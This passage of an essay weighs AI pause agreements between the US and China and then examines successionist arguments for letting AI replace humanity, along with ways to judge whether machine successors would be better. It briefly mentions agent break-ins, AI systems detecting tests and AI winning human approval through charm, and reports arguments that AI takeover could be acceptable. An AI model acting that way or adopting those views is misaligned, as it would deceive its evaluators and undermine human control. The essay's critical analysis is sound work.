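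An agreement could avoid this by closing the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, China might accept Plan A because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The formula supports that argument. A weaker state with a 12% chance of winning on equal terms gets 0.12 from a pause that keeps the gap, at most 0.32 from racing while the leader pauses, and 0.50 from a pause that gives both sides equal chances. The leader would also prefer the tie to a mutual race if C were above about 1.7. But it would be giving up a likely victory, and its politicians would have to defend that at home.

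The model is more favorable to a moratorium than its title suggests, because a state that "pauses" can still win, and when both pause, one of them is certain to build a safe superintelligence. This is closer to very careful development than to a halt. If pausing instead meant stopping, and a world without superintelligence were worth no more to a state than losing, a mutual halt between equal states with W = 1 would be stable only if C were above about 5.7. No value of C, however large, would then make it worthwhile for one state to stop while the other races. If the states valued the world as it is half as much as winning, the threshold for a mutual halt would fall to about 2.3. A real ban therefore depends much more on verification than the published thresholds imply.

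Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out third countries, domestic politics and the chance to respond to a rival's move. Their paper refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. But it can't show that either government's C is now above the threshold, because C depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the prize.

### What Washington and Beijing said

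Roussel and colleagues say governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety tests, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year, and the safety institutes that followed. These were real changes, but none required a country to give up any capability.

The reactions to Amodei's first essay in September 2026 were discouraging. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump described efforts to get his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In the model's terms, he treated W as large and C as small.

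A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called for cooperation but condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was responding mainly to Amodei's call, elsewhere in the essay, for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to his warning that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A few days earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models on a large scale, an accusation China's commerce ministry denied.

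Amodei's combination of chip controls and cooperation is harder to carry out than it looks, because a larger lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down but gives China less to gain from an agreement that preserves that lead. Washington could still offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, which would give China a reason to sign, but Amodei wants to keep the controls.

Governments did accept some measures. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The hotline doesn't slow development, but it lets each country learn about the other's accidents, and a series of frightening ones could raise C for both governments.

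Vinge's prediction has held so far, but for a narrower reason than he gave. Both governments have acted as though the prize outweighs the danger, and evidence could change that belief. When Axios asked about the political obstacles to Plan A, co-author Kokotajlo replied that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### How a pause can backfire

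Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his models, but he also lists ways a real pause could do harm. Several involve evasion. Work might move underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. States that had signed an agreement might cheat. If the rules exempted national security, research might move from companies to armed forces, which would have more interest in weapons and less in openness.

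Delaying or limiting development badly could create other dangers. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Poor regulation might keep safety staff busy with forms instead of research. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* adds three more dangers from Bostrom's list: a campaign for a pause could intensify competition between countries, unused computing power could make later progress more explosive, and a pause could lead to giving up superintelligence permanently.

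Bostrom lists these possibilities without estimating how likely any of them is, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. It is most useful for comparing designs. A treaty with inspections protects better against cheating than a voluntary pause, and a law without a military exemption would prevent one of the worst outcomes, though governments would be reluctant to pass it. Overhang is a particular problem for Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software from about 2030 while computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed then, developers could resume the race with about ten thousand times as much computing power.

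A co-author of Plan A gives a "great future" a 95% chance if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. That figure is an advocate's guess about a scenario in which the American government makes only good decisions. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by the same author, says that a crude slowdown is probably still better than none, but that managing a slowdown well matters more than having one at all. A crude slowdown might, for example, limit all computing equally because officials could not tell safety research from the research they wanted to stop.

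### Surveillance and concentrated power

The less equipment a dangerous project needs, the more monitoring enforcement requires. As long as such a project takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and a handful of factories, and most people would never notice. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would already affect universities and small companies, and its restrictions on research would extend to conversations between colleagues. If a dangerous AI could eventually run on ordinary computers, governments would have to monitor ordinary people or abandon the ban. A permanent ban might therefore come to require Goertzel's Nanny, which watches everybody all the time.

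A long delay is therefore likely to become more intrusive over time, and Plan A is meant to finish before that happens. Governments could also slow progress in chips and algorithms, but Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping that progress entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

The same arrangements concentrate power. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide what AI research the rest of the world may do. Plan A would put almost all advanced AI in a few licensed places, which would make it easier to inspect but also easier to seize. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would take over the private companies developing it. Mutual inspection offers some protection, since each government would see if the other began to misuse its machines, but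 it would do little for the citizens of either country if both governments tolerated the misuse.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that governments might write an indefinite pause into law because they fear what AI could do. A pause could also become indefinite without anyone choosing that outcome. The draft treaty ends when superintelligence is safe to build, but nobody can prove that beforehand, and the officials who decide would be blamed far more for a disaster than for another year of waiting. Inspectors and their agencies would also have a reason to prolong the pause, since ending it would threaten their jobs.

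The history of arms control suggests that agreements between rivals collapse more often than they become permanent, because either rival can leave. Permanence becomes the greater danger once the enforcers no longer need anyone's consent. Those who want a pause can reduce both dangers by agreeing at the start on what would count as evidence of safety, who would judge it, and what happens if they cannot agree.

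## Would it be acceptable for better machines to replace humanity?

People who argue about how long to delay superintelligence mostly agree that humanity should keep its place in the world. Successionists, however, think that succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of intelligence and power, could be acceptable or even good. If they are right, a delay meant to keep humans in charge protects something less important than most people suppose.

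### Who wants a successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its knowledge and culture instead of its genes. He expected them to displace biological people. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these children every advantage and bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. He thought of the end of the human species much as one might think of the death of parents who have lived long lives and leave capable children behind, which is not a catastrophe.

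In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, divided people into Cosmists, who want to build machines of godlike intelligence, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them because the machines might exterminate humanity. He expected a war between the two groups and feared it would kill billions of people. His Cosmists accept the danger because they think creating such minds matters more than the survival of one species.

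People who could fund such machines later joined the debate. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the exchange in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Richard Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and reward. His *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

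The best recent account of the movement is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). It describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, organised the event. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff of think tanks that help shape American AI policy. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

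Vox also traces the influence of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints".

It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Not everyone who attended Faggella's symposium agreed with it. The former congressman Brad Carson went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, so even Faggella seems to think successionists are rare. But a small group could still matter. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their private beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of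 civilisation.

Jan Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's paper on timing, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea spreads because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and people can relieve the pain by coming to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He may well be right about some of them, but a belief held for comfort can still be true, so the arguments for replacement still need an answer.

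### Fading out, losing dominance and dying by force

Successionists differ in how they imagine humanity being replaced. People might choose to have fewer children until no humans are left. Humanity might peacefully lose its dominance, living on while machines make the discoveries, own most of the wealth and settle the galaxy. Or the machines might kill everyone.

Alexander describes two futures, of which he could accept only the first. In that one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully beside people for a while, then leave with some cyborgs to colonise the galaxy. The humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they enjoy robot partners more than real relationships. In the second, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall between the two.

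*Alignment and succession*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, draws a related distinction between two views. "Control successionism" is the view that humans should not steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe without humans or any other organic life could be at least as good as ours if AIs had experiences in it. Someone could accept either view without the other. For example, a person might think machines would govern better than humans but still want humans to exist.

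Even a peaceful loss of dominance could lead to a worse outcome, because people could not stop the machines from later harming them and would have to rely on the machines' goodwill. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) presents a draft letter to future AI systems, updating an earlier one by James Miller, Olle Häggström and others. The letter gives reasons for preserving humanity that are intended not to depend on a human point of view.

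### Species and welfare

Page's complaint about Musk assumes that belonging to a species has no moral weight in itself. On this view, two beings who suffer equally have an equal claim to relief, whether their minds run on neurons or silicon. Most people now reject similar distinctions based on race or sex, and many have extended their concern to animals. Sutton applies the principle to AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

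Species neutrality is plausible, but it does not by itself support replacing humanity, because it gives a person's interests the same weight as a machine's. The case for replacement also requires that a world with more or better welfare is a better world, whoever enjoys it, and that machines would enjoy more.

Faggella told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of experience and value that humans cannot imagine, he thinks people should let it. In his view, insisting on humanity would tie every moral hope to "23 chromosomes". He wants to see the growth of what he calls "potentia", which is meant to be broader than happiness or intelligence.

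Faggella's argument depends heavily on whether anyone could tell that a machine had more of this quality. Even if someone could, the torch image does not support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. Faggella needs a further reason why humanity should not continue alongside the machines. Derek Shiller, whose argument comes below, tries to supply one.

### Evolution and inevitability

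Sutton also gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two arguments that do not depend on welfare. The first is that succession is the next stage in a very long development. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which spreads by copying itself. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but now they are starting to design minds, and those minds will design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of this and could choose to regard AIs as their offspring.

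But a process can be natural, ancient and impressive without leading anywhere good. Evolution produced parasites, and it favours whatever survives and multiplies, however miserable its life is. As the philosopher David Hume argued, facts alone never settle what ought to happen. Patel objected that Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to the next generation if it were going to be Nazi. He also reminded Sutton that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s had good reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

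Sutton's account also fits current AI poorly. He says designed intelligence is intelligence people understand, but Pachocki, who runs OpenAI's research, says developers grow their systems more than they design them.

The second argument is that succession will happen anyway. Sutton reasons that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should run, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, and that they will not stop at the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that AIs or technologically augmented humans will succeed present-day humans, and that it is sensible to think positively about this and try to make it go well.

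The last step is doubtful because the most intelligent people today are seldom the most powerful, though a gap in intelligence as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees might be decisive. The step about world government also leaves out more limited cooperation. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles for decades without ever agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans, so the future could still belong to people's own descendants.

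Even if the replacement of humanity were inevitable, that would not be a reason to hurry it. Death is inevitable, and people still go to the doctor to delay it. Sutton himself says that some ways for humanity to be succeeded are much better than others, which is a reason to take time over the transition.

He also wants any change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the change being inevitable, because people cannot refuse something that will happen whatever they decide. He warns against feeling entitled to control the distant future. He suggests that people concentrate on their own goals and families, since plans for the whole world lead to conflict, but building a successor to humanity would itself be such a plan.

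### Shiller's argument, step by step

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most careful case for replacing humanity with machines. Shiller proposes that humanity arrange its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have its resources. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have artificial children rather than biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last.

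1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to give those minds much better lives than human lives.
3. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures would turn them into good lives more efficiently than humans do.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs them comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are.
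5. Humanity could come to an end at comparatively little cost to people alive at the time.

**Conscious machines.** Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, though he gives a short argument for this much like the one Chalmers uses for uploading. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether a particular machine was conscious. That doubt matters more for replacement than for anything else people might do with AI. Someone who cares only about expected welfare, and thinks the successors would live ten times as well as humans if they were conscious, should favour replacement even if the chance of consciousness were only 11%. Most people would find it reckless to accept an 89% chance that nobody is left to experience anything. People could also avoid the gamble by keeping humans around while they investigated whether the machines were conscious.

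**Better lives.** Shiller argues that evolution shaped human bodies and minds for survival, and left people with ageing, unfulfillable desires, cruelty and prejudice. Designers of machines could leave these out. One objection is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. Shiller replies that designers could include exactly as much imperfection as is good for a creature, and that nobody thinks they are lucky to be susceptible to cancer. Another is that people might improve themselves instead. He answers that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix.

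These replies are good if designers can choose a mind's traits, which Shiller expected to be comparatively easy. It has not been easy so far, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed. Developers may get better at it, but in 2026 this is the premise with the most evidence against it.

**Limited resources.** Without this premise, the argument would support creating happy machines but not removing people. Shiller was thinking of the Earth, much of which humans have turned into farmland. The premise matters much less on a larger scale. If machines settled every star in the Virgo Supercluster except the Sun, humanity would be using about one star in ten trillion. Shiller's own principle requires sacrifices only when they greatly improve the future, and replacing humanity would then improve it by only about one part in ten trillion.

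He comes close to conceding this when he allows that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, since eight billion people on one planet would be a token number compared with a galaxy full of machines.

**Duties to future generations.** Shiller defends this premise by starting from the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to enrich ourselves in ways that harm future people far more than they benefit us, such as by burning coal without restraint. But climate policy also affects which couples have children and when, so the people who suffer from the warming would mostly never have existed if we had burned less coal. If burning the coal is still wrong, the reason cannot be that it makes those particular people worse off. It must be that we chose a future with less well-being when a better one was available. In that case, Shiller argues, we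 also have a reason to choose a future with more well-being.

This is a strong argument for caring how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be, but it is less convincing about who they should be. Shiller borrows the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. But if a couple could either have a child of their own or carry an embryo from strangers that would probably grow into a somewhat happier person, few people would think they did anything wrong by having their own.

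Shiller might not object to their choice. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people choose for themselves, and concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do. But if an ordinary wish for a child of one's own can outweigh his reason for replacement, it is a weak reason for ending the species. He also finds it about as plausible that people should remove all other animals from Earth, to make room for artificial creatures and end suffering in the wild. Many readers will take that as a sign of an earlier mistake in the argument, and Shiller accepts that sceptics may read the whole paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

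**A painless ending.** Shiller argues that the last humans need not be lonely or desperate, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives this some support, arguing that people's lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after them, and that artificial offspring could be those lives. But this is a reason to create such beings rather than to replace humanity with them, and biological grandchildren would serve the same purpose for anyone who has them.

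For people who want humanity to continue, its end is itself a great loss, even if the last years are comfortable. But a voluntary programme probably would not end humanity. It would leave a smaller population of people who did not want to be replaced, and that population could grow. Suppose that 99% of people stopped having biological children and the remaining 1% went on having three per couple. If they had the room, their descendants would number eight billion within twelve generations.

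### Rights against replacement

Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force, but some successionists would tolerate it. Alexander asks them to imagine an alien fleet heading for Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than us, and intercepted messages show that they plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander thinks calling this bigotry would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

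Alexander's explanation is that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that superiority does not give a being the right to kill. A successionist could answer that rights are only rules for producing good results, and that replacing us would produce better ones. But this treats people as containers for welfare, so that nothing important is lost if a contented person dies painlessly and a happier one takes their place. The person who died had plans, friends and a right not to be killed, and a stranger's happiness does not make up for any of that.

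Rights offer less protection against gradual change. A reader of *Alignment and succession* pointed out that people could lose control of the world through a long series of transactions that violated nobody's property rights. And nobody is entitled to have other people keep having children. So although these rights rule out killing and theft, humanity could still gradually die out or lose its dominance without anyone violating them.

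### Loyalty to humanity

Some opponents of succession argue that it is acceptable for people to favour humanity because it is theirs, whether or not machines are better. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of this position in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets it out in detail and answers its critics.

Williams began by denying that the universe has a point of view. He argued that things are important only to someone, and human beings are important to us. In his summary of the lecture, which appears in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that people who call this a prejudice like racism are themselves projecting "human attitudes onto the universe". Philosophers such as Peter Singer would replace species membership with properties such as sentience or rationality. Williams asked why those properties should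 count. If they count because they matter to us, being human counts for the same reason. He asked anyone who called them simply better to say from whose standpoint.

This is a serious challenge to Faggella's "cosmic questions". Faggella wants more consciousness, but the universe has no such preference, and others may want something else.

Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and kinder than humans, who conclude that removing our prejudices, or humanity itself, would improve the world. He thought that anyone who rejected loyalty to humanity would have no principled way to resist them. Singer accepted this. He wrote that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery, the courageous thing would be to side with what is right rather than with the tribe. Savulescu held that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau replies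 that this doesn't answer Williams, who was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

The obvious worry about Williams's view is that racists and nationalists also appeal to loyalty. Williams knew this and thought that loyalty to a group could be honourable or vicious. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, objects that Williams never says why partiality to humans should need no justification when other kinds of partiality do. The notes also argue that suffering is bad in itself, and that one can say so without claiming to speak for the universe.

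Parents may spend their money on their own children instead of on more talented strangers, but they may not harm the strangers. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify declining to create a successor, or keeping the Earth for people, but not cruelty to conscious machines that already exist. The argument from loyalty is therefore strongest before such machines exist, because there is nobody yet to wrong. Once they exist, any restriction on them must be justified with their interests in mind too.

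Who counts as one of us is also less clear than it seems. Savulescu asks how people would react if they discovered that half the population was made of silicon. They probably would not mind much, which he takes as proof that species does not matter. Grau takes it as proof that the everyday idea of a human being was never about genes or carbon, so the silicon neighbours would count as human. If Grau is right, Williams's loyalty might one day extend to machines that had grown up among people and shared their lives, though not to machines that had only read everything people wrote. That would bring Williams's position closer to Sutton's and Moravec's.

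### Panickssery's family argument

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, opposes the replacement of humanity because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to loving her family. Her argument does not rely on a theory of value, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she will not support doing the same to humanity.

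She accepts change if it is gradual enough. She has no complaint about chimpanzee-like ancestors evolving into humans, because each generation was the child of the one before. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might agree to have her own genes edited one at a time until she resembled a very distant descendant, provided she could think about each step and endorse it. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, she would want people to build a worthy successor. But she rejects a better successor as a reason to choose extinction.

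She says that biology gave her this preference. One reader replied that biology also gave him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress, so having an instinct is not enough to justify it. Another answered that people can keep a preference for their own kind without sacrificing their other goals, which is not true of a taste for revenge. That is a better defence than biology, but it works only if there is room for both humans and machines to live. If there isn't, as the first reader pointed out, the preference conflicts with a wish for more happiness and more kinds of mind.

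A reader of *Alignment and succession* raised a different objection. He felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to machines living then, since neither would have much in common with him. Partiality does weaken with distance, and few people love their descendants 400 generations away. But no generation ever has to decide about remote descendants alone, because whenever the human line ends, the last generation will have no children and their parents will have no grandchildren. Panickssery says she values every step in the chain of generations for itself.

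The same essay from No Set Gauge recommends a "certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their place in the world without first proving that they are the best use of its atoms. A reader replied that the founders of AI companies and the AIs could say the same of themselves. Without some limit, this principle lets the strongest do as they like. Rights provide such a limit, and they apply to both humans and machines.

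One of Panickssery's readers suggested dividing the universe. People who want ordinary human lives would get everything within a billion light years, and those who want strange new minds would get the rest. This would satisfy most people on both sides, but another reader doubted that it would end the conflict. Someone who cares about animal suffering doesn't accept it just because another galaxy is free of it. Future people might likewise decide that having an unenhanced child is abuse, and try to stop it everywhere.

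### If the machines really were better

Even if people knew for certain that their successors would be conscious, and happier, wiser and kinder than any human being, killing humans to make way for them would still be wrong. If the successors did the killing, that would also be inconsistent with their supposed kindness.

It would be acceptable for humanity to fade out voluntarily. If people who had lived with such machines for generations came to prefer them to biological children, nobody would have wronged anyone. A reader of *Alignment and succession* imagines a future parent who finds their copy of Claude 17 so compassionate and poetic that they want it as their descendant. He asks why someone who expects to feel this way in fifty years shouldn't agree now. One reason is that the feeling would count as evidence only if nobody had manipulated the parent into it, and we can't check that in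 advance. Another is that people who wait can still change their minds, which would be impossible after extinction.

A peaceful loss of human dominance is harder to judge. Even if the machines ran things well, as they probably would, people could object that nobody had asked them, and that they no longer governed themselves or understood the world they lived in. Those are real losses, but some people would accept them for the benefits. People could also hand over decisions to machines without being replaced by them.

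Successionists would be right that a permanent ban on such machines would prevent an enormous number of excellent lives. On an impersonal view, that would be a tragedy even if humans continued to live happily. Loyalty to humanity could excuse people for keeping the nearest star for themselves, but it would hardly excuse them for keeping all the others empty.

Someone who sincerely wants a worthy successor to humanity has no reason to follow Verdon's advice to build AI as fast as possible. Bostrom's point that even a very long delay would lose only a small part of the future is equally true if machines are the ones who live in it, and a successor that turned out to be unconscious or cruel could lose all of it. Alexander observes that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they could trust with decisions about their own fate. People who want such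 a successor therefore have as much reason as anyone to want that work finished first.

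## How could anyone tell that the machines were better?

A chess novice can tell who has won because the rules define winning, but no such rules exist for judging which civilisation is better. People who want machines to inherit the world therefore have to say what would make the machines better and how anyone could check. Checking becomes harder as people understand less of what the machines do and why.

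Writers on succession have proposed several standards. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks whether the machines would be conscious, be separate individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. Faggella also wants consciousness, along with growth in "potentia", and describes a worthy successor as one so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He doesn't accept just any powerful machine, and *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026) also covers forms of succession to avoid. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks when an AI that does not share human aims would still do something valuable with the universe.

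### Consciousness and the capacity for a good life

Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. If people are lucky, he writes, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and any machine clever enough to outcompete them will be at least as conscious as they are. If they are unlucky, only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness, and a machine could be brilliant without being conscious. He adds that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them.

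The neuroscientist Anil Seth expects the unlucky case, at least for current kinds of AI. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but would be more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. On this view, making a language model much larger would bring it no closer to having experiences.

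Some doubters make the point more precise with the idea of autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system builds and maintains itself, as a living cell does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that he doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, and that even if it does, engineers could design a fairly standard AI system to meet a minimal version of the requirement. Someone who agrees with Seth can answer that a minimal version is not enough, but would then have to say how much self-maintenance is enough, and why.

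*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) also starts from living things. It gives a formal account of how embodied organisms produced by natural selection organise themselves. Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, disagree about machines. The philosopher David Pearce told him that a digital mind is an oxymoron. In Pearce's view, animal nervous systems are special because they bind separate sensations into a single experience. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin suggests in his episode that moral value may exist outside biology.

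A good test would make these disagreements less important, but it is hard to see what the test would be. An AI's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence, because the AI learned to write from billions of pages by people who describe theirs. Developers could train a system on text with all such descriptions removed and see whether it still raised the subject. Researchers could also look inside a system for the features that a theory connects with consciousness, but the result would be only as reliable as the theory.

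Any such test is also hard to calibrate, because people can only find out how often it is right by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Doctors can try a test of consciousness on patients who are awake and on patients under deep anaesthesia. But no machine is conscious by everyone's agreement, so nobody in 2026 can say whether a test for machines is right 95% of the time or no better than chance.

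Even if the machines were conscious, people would need to know whether their experiences were good, since a conscious being can be miserable. Scientists study this in animals by looking at what an animal will give up to avoid something. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in an AI, which may avoid things only because its developers trained it to. The question matters for succession because a galaxy full of machines that suffer while they work would be worse than an empty one.

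### Individuals, art and curiosity

Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. He thinks AI is on course for this in one sense, since millions of copies of a model run at once, but he isn't sure whether a large group of copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Companies now routinely assign teams of agents to a problem, each with its own task and record of its work, but this division of labour isn't enough to make them individuals. Better evidence would come from giving copies separate memories and different experiences for a long time, and seeing whether they developed lasting differences in what they wanted.

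How much individuality matters depends on the theory of value. Someone who simply adds up pleasure might be content with a single enormous happy mind, but friendship, argument and love require at least two minds, so someone who values them would not be.

Alexander points out that almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, gives an AI a reason to study physics. But he suggests that art may come mostly from the human drive to show off, and that music may be a by-product of how the brain happens to work. Developers who optimised an AI ruthlessly for one purpose might remove both without noticing.

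The mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that AI has scientific ability, but weak evidence that it has curiosity. People had wondered about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a person chose the problem. To look for curiosity, researchers could give a system spare computing power and no instructions, and watch what it investigated. They would still have to rule out imitation, since a model trained on thousands of biographies of scientists can copy how a curious person behaves.

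Faggella's potentia is harder to test than anything on Alexander's list, because nobody has said how to measure it. Similar-sounding quantities with mathematical definitions give absurd results when maximised. By one standard measure, the most complex string of symbols is a random one, but a universe of random noise would not be a worthy successor. Potentia might instead mean growth in the variety of life that leaves room for individuals. That definition is more attractive, but it already depends on a judgement about which kinds of growth are good.

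### What the machines would do with the universe

Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI deserves kind treatment, which depends mainly on whether it can suffer, and whether people should be happy for it to get what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve protection from pain and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Christiano thinks the AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than its experiences do, and he worries that people who rightly care about its welfare will end up trusting its choices too.

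He also gives an unusually definite standard. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction counts as 0 and an aligned AI as 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

Many people imagine AIs as humanity's children, who would spread through space making strange art of their own. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing its own strange equivalent of maximising profit. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett complains that low estimates of unaligned AI's value often rest on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, citing a Twitter poll as support. The complaint has less force against Christiano, because corporations are real and clever, and they already pursue aims that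 few people would want to govern a galaxy.

When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought might change the figure to zero or to more than 90%. Even so, he believes some unaligned AIs would meet his standard.

Christiano's best candidate for a successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer. People would simulate an Earth, wait for evolution to produce intelligent beings, and hand them control of the real world. These beings would have evolved much as humans did, so there would be some reason to expect them to have similar values. The builders could also watch how they behaved, in particular whether they would treat another civilisation as they would want to be treated. Christiano calls this a hopelessly impractical way to build AI, but it shows what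 strong evidence would look like. People would know where the successor's values came from, and would have seen how it behaved when it believed its situation was real.

Today's systems offer neither kind of evidence, because their developers cannot fully explain what training produces, and some systems can often tell when they are being tested. Christiano also expects developers to become able to optimise AI to seem sympathetic. His automated PepsiCo could then be better than people at seeming human, and anyone who questioned it would look like a monster. This is a serious problem for Faggella's idea that people would gladly prefer a worthy successor, because a machine could win their preference through charm. The preference is evidence that the machine is worthy only if people formed it without the machine's influence.

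### What a test would be worth

Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, and one run by a successor is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. Replacing humanity now is then worth 1.5 on average. If people wait for a test that is always right, half the time they will learn that the successor is good and get 3, and half the time they will learn that it is worthless and keep their own future, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth 2 on average.

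A real test would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time for both good and bad successors. After a favourable result, there is an 80% chance that the successor is good, so replacing humanity is worth 2.4. After an unfavourable result, replacement is worth only 0.6, so it is better for people to keep their own future, which is worth 1. The two results are equally likely, so waiting for the test is worth 1.7 on average.

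| How often the test is right | Value of replacing humanity after a favourable result | Value of replacing humanity after an unfavourable result | Value of waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A test of machine consciousness that is at most two-thirds accurate adds nothing for people who want the best average outcome, because it could not change their decision. Even after an unfavourable result, replacing humanity would be worth at least as much on average as the human future, so they could go ahead whatever the test showed. Without calibration, nobody can know whether a test exceeds two-thirds accuracy, even though that sounds like an easy standard.

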